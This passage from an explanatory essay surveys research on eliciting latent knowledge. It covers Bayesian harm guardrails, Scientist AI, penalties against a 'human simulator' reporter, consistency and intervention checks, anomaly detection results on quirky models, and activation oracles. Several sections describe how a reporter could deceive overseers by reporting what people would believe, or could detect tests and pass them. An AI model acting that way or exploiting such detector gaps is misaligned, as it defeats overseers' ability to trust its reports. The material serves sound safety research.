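The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm in the set is never below the true one. It requires α to be below δ*P**, where *P** is the prior probability of the true theory. If *P** is 5% and the developers accept a 10% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.005. If *P** is one in a million, α has to be below one in ten million, and the set may fill up with strange theories that predict harm from everything. The developers don't know *P**, so they have to guess how small it might be.

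Bengio and colleagues discuss the problem of the two reporters in terms of two theories. Under the first, *H* = 1 when harm has occurred, and under the second, *H* = 1 when someone has recorded that harm occurred. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, perhaps dramatically. Until then, a small enough α keeps both in the set with high probability. If the true theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can veto the first act of tampering without determining which theory is right. It may not get a second chance, because the evidence after a missed attempt counts against the theory that would have triggered the veto.

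They tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the theories' estimates of harm, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can mislead, because an agent that accepts a 10% risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

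### What a veto costs

All three methods avoid the need to choose between the reporters, but they assume that the set already contains the true hypothesis, with enough weight to affect the result. If the ensemble contains only human simulators, they will all approve the transistor attack, and their agreement will make it look safe. The methods therefore don't remove any of the difficulties of getting a truthful reporter into the ensemble. Searching for plans that pass the veto makes a gap in the set more dangerous, because the search favours plans with harms that every hypothesis misses. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

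Adding hypotheses makes a gap less likely but stops more good plans. If 20 rivals each object to a separate 2% of the good plans, the veto stops 40% of them. The table shows how the share of good plans stopped depends on the number of rivals and how much their false alarms overlap.

| Rivals, each objecting to 2% of good plans | Separate alarms | Independent alarms | Identical alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
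| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% | 2% |

Training the hypotheses to disagree tends to push them towards the "separate" column, which is one reason to worry about pursuing diversity for its own sake.

Requiring two objections to stop a plan would make false alarms much less of a problem. With 20 rivals, this rule would stop about 6% of good plans if false alarms were independent, and none if no two rivals ever raised a false alarm about the same plan. But a single truthful reporter alongside 19 simulators could then never stop a theft that fooled all the simulators.

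Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose 1,000 proposed plans include 990 good ones and ten hidden thefts. Twenty rivals with separate alarms, one of them truthful, would stop all ten thefts and 396 good plans, or about 40 good plans per theft. That may be acceptable when protecting a diamond. If the developers think there is only a 25% chance that the ensemble includes the truthful reporter, the expected ratio rises to about 160 good plans blocked per theft prevented. The developers also need a safe fallback after a veto, and doing nothing may be the worst option when the vault is under attack.

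### Scientist AI

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* assumed that somebody could supply a predictor with the right posterior probabilities. The Scientist AI programme is an attempt to design one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed an AI with no goals of its own, whose predictions people can trace back through its reasoning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal safety argument.

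Their main idea, which bears directly on the two reporters, is to add a processing step before training that rewrites ordinary text as a record that somebody said something, such as "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault". The step reserves the plain form, "the diamond is in the vault", for direct measurements, proven statements and hypotheses about the world. When the system tries to explain why the guard wrote the sentence, one explanation it has to consider is that the diamond is there. A user can then ask about the person's statement to learn what a person would say, or about the diamond to learn the truth.

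This gives the truthful reporter and the human simulator different questions to answer, which is a real improvement on asking a single question. But the plain form has to acquire the right meaning, and for most subjects the training data contain few plain facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because one fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate account of each. They say this premise needs empirical validation. It is plausible where people are mostly right, but where a camera fools everybody, "it looks as if the diamond is there" explains their statements equally well.

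The 2026 guardrail also compares acting with abstaining, which partly addresses unsafe refusals. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds rise by 2.3.

The safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

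*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because a harmful plan needs many matching errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

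The theorem is most useful for ruling out an AI that becomes deliberately deceptive by chance. It is less useful against a human simulator, which has no plan. All of a simulator's errors follow from one simple rule, "say what people would believe", so they may not be as improbable as a long series of coincidences. Safety is also relative to the posterior that the predictor is trained to approximate. If the data don't contain enough information to recognise a hazard, even a perfectly trained predictor will miss it, and this wouldn't count as a failure under the theorem.

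Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. The two papers are compatible, because the impossibility result applies only if training doesn't favor one candidate over another, and Bengio and colleagues assume in their argument for Scientist AI that it does.

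### Penalising the human simulator

The other response to an unsettled dispute is to use evidence about how a reporter works. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same training error, so if an extra penalty is larger for the simulator, even a small one is enough to make training select the other reporter. Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties, and for each they described a possible world in which it favours the simulator instead.

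Penalising complexity may favour a truthful reporter over a human simulator only while the predictor is small. The simulator has to model how a person thinks, whereas the truthful reporter only has to translate the predictor's variables into a few human concepts. But the model of the person has a fixed size, while the translation may grow with the predictor. Suppose simulating a person always takes a million parameters. Translating a small predictor's state might take 100,000, but translating a far larger one's might take ten million, and the penalty would then favour the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question makes each translation smaller but doesn't remove the problem. If the predictor tracked fields and atoms, even reporting how many people are in a room might take a long translation.

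A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a truthful reporter can look up the result, while a simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would believe. The advantage could grow as scenes become harder to interpret. The counterexample is a training set of scenes that people can interpret easily. Simulation then takes little computation, but looking things up in a predictor with 10 trillion variables takes a lot. Adding very hard scenes doesn't necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on them, for instance if a scene contains an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones and left open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could overcome it.

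Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, such as the predicted footage, which it computes last. A truthful reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. A simulator, which reports what the overseer would believe, has to wait, because a later clue, such as a tear in the robber's screen, might change that belief. The method fails if the robber rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal. It is then certain that the overseer will think the diamond is safe, but not yet settled whether it will be stolen. A reporter that stops at the earliest sufficient clue would therefore answer that the diamond is safe, even if the robber goes on to steal it.

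Another difference is that a simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents footage in the same way, while a truthful reporter translates for one particular predictor. Developers could penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. However, a simulator could check whether it is attached to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a vast simulation built on a few physical laws would be.

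### Comparing answers across scenes

A reporter's answers may look plausible for each scene but odd when compared across scenes. If two scenes are almost identical and the reporter reports tampering only in the one where people could see it, that suggests the reporter is a simulator. Because a simulator treats each scene separately, keeping its answers consistent across many scenes might take more computation than answering truthfully.

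Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. They suspect that a set of false but consistent answers always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would reveal the truth. Whether finding such answers takes more work than translating honestly is an open question. They argue that it may not, but describe their argument as far from watertight. Scientist AI relies on a similar check, based on the expectation that a false explanation will violate the laws of probability somewhere among its stated steps and receive a lower score.

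The Alignment Research Center considered a more specific version that penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly. It would penalise the human simulator for changing its answer between the robber's ninth attempt and the tenth. But a small change can have a large real effect, as when a slightly harder push sends a ball over an edge. A truthful reporter then has to change its answer abruptly, so it is penalised too.

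One contest entry went further and used the reporter to intervene on the predictor. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one answer, such as "Is the diamond still there?", then rerun the later computation and check whether the other answers still make sense. If the reporter reads the variables that represent the diamond, removing the diamond should have sensible effects. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that checks a fixed part of the predictor's state for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats them as a coded instruction to answer as a person would in an imaginary scene without a diamond. Training that rewards passing the test could produce this simulator, contrived as it seems, if the trick were easier to learn than translation.

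These penalties escape the limit on answers and labels because they can separate two reporters that behave identically. But they assume that honest translation scores lower than simulation on whichever measure the developers penalise. Each counterexample describes a world where this assumption is false, but doesn't show that we live in one. Developers could measure both scores in small models where they know the truth, but the main worry is that the penalty for translation rises as predictors grow, so a good result on a small model might not hold for larger ones.

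### Asking whether an answer arises for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, is a less demanding goal than building a truthful reporter. In ordinary scenes, the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. On the robber's tenth attempt, it forecasts the same footage because a screen is playing a film. A detector learns what the predictor's internal activity looks like in trusted cases and flags new cases where the same output seems to have a different cause. It can do this without identifying the new cause or containing the true hypothesis.

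Detectors can be tested on "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors were partly responding to an unfamiliar name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with names not used in training. Detection became harder on nearly every task.

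They tried many detectors on two models, in two settings. In the "online" setting, a detector is given only trusted cases beforehand, as it would be if it had to catch the first attempt at tampering. In the "offline" setting, it is also given the unlabelled test cases, and it performs modestly better. The best offline detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks other than arithmetic, average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements discriminated much less well here than a similar probe had in earlier work on models with hidden triggers, even though such training might seem ideal for separating truth from human belief.

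If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for normal and anomalous cases, a veto that catches 95% of anomalies would also flag about 31% of normal cases at an AUROC of 0.94, and about 69% at 0.79. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests.

Encouragingly, the detectors could tell Alice-like cases from Bob-like ones even on questions where both rules give the same answer. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on the rest. This suggests that it was detecting how the model reached its answer, not just whether the answer was wrong.

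A weakness of the method is that a strange process can produce a right answer. A strong AI may protect the diamond in ways that no trusted scene contains, and a good detector would flag those plans too. If a trusted scene contains tampering that nobody noticed, the detector will learn to treat tampering as normal. The method avoids deciding which reporter is right, but it relies on the trusted scenes to cover the harmless reasons for an answer and none of the harmful ones.

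### Reading the model's activations

A tool that could read the predictor's beliefs directly would make the reporters unnecessary. In 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are language models trained as general-purpose explainers of activations. A user could ask one about the diamond, or about why the predictor expects the footage to look normal. Friedl and colleagues cite activation oracles as one method for predicting what a language model believes.

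An oracle is a kind of reporter, so it too could learn to report what a person would believe. Varied training questions make that rule harder to learn if a person couldn't guess many of the answers from the visible text. For example, the trainers might hide an instruction from the oracle and train it to recover the instruction from the activations, which would reward reading the activations over guessing from the text. This wouldn't necessarily teach the oracle to report the truth rather than what a person would believe when the activations represent both.

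Tests with planted secrets have the same gap, because finding a secret word shows only that a tool can read what a model conceals. Testing the vault case requires a model that represents both the diamond's real position and the overseer's mistaken belief about it, and a tool that picks the right one without having been trained on similar disputes. Friedl and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't test activation oracles this way, though they call for more models with hidden knowledge for stress-testing elicitation methods. Researchers could build such a test by training a model on a subject where they know the truth and most people hold a predictable false belief, then training the oracle only on questions that people get right.
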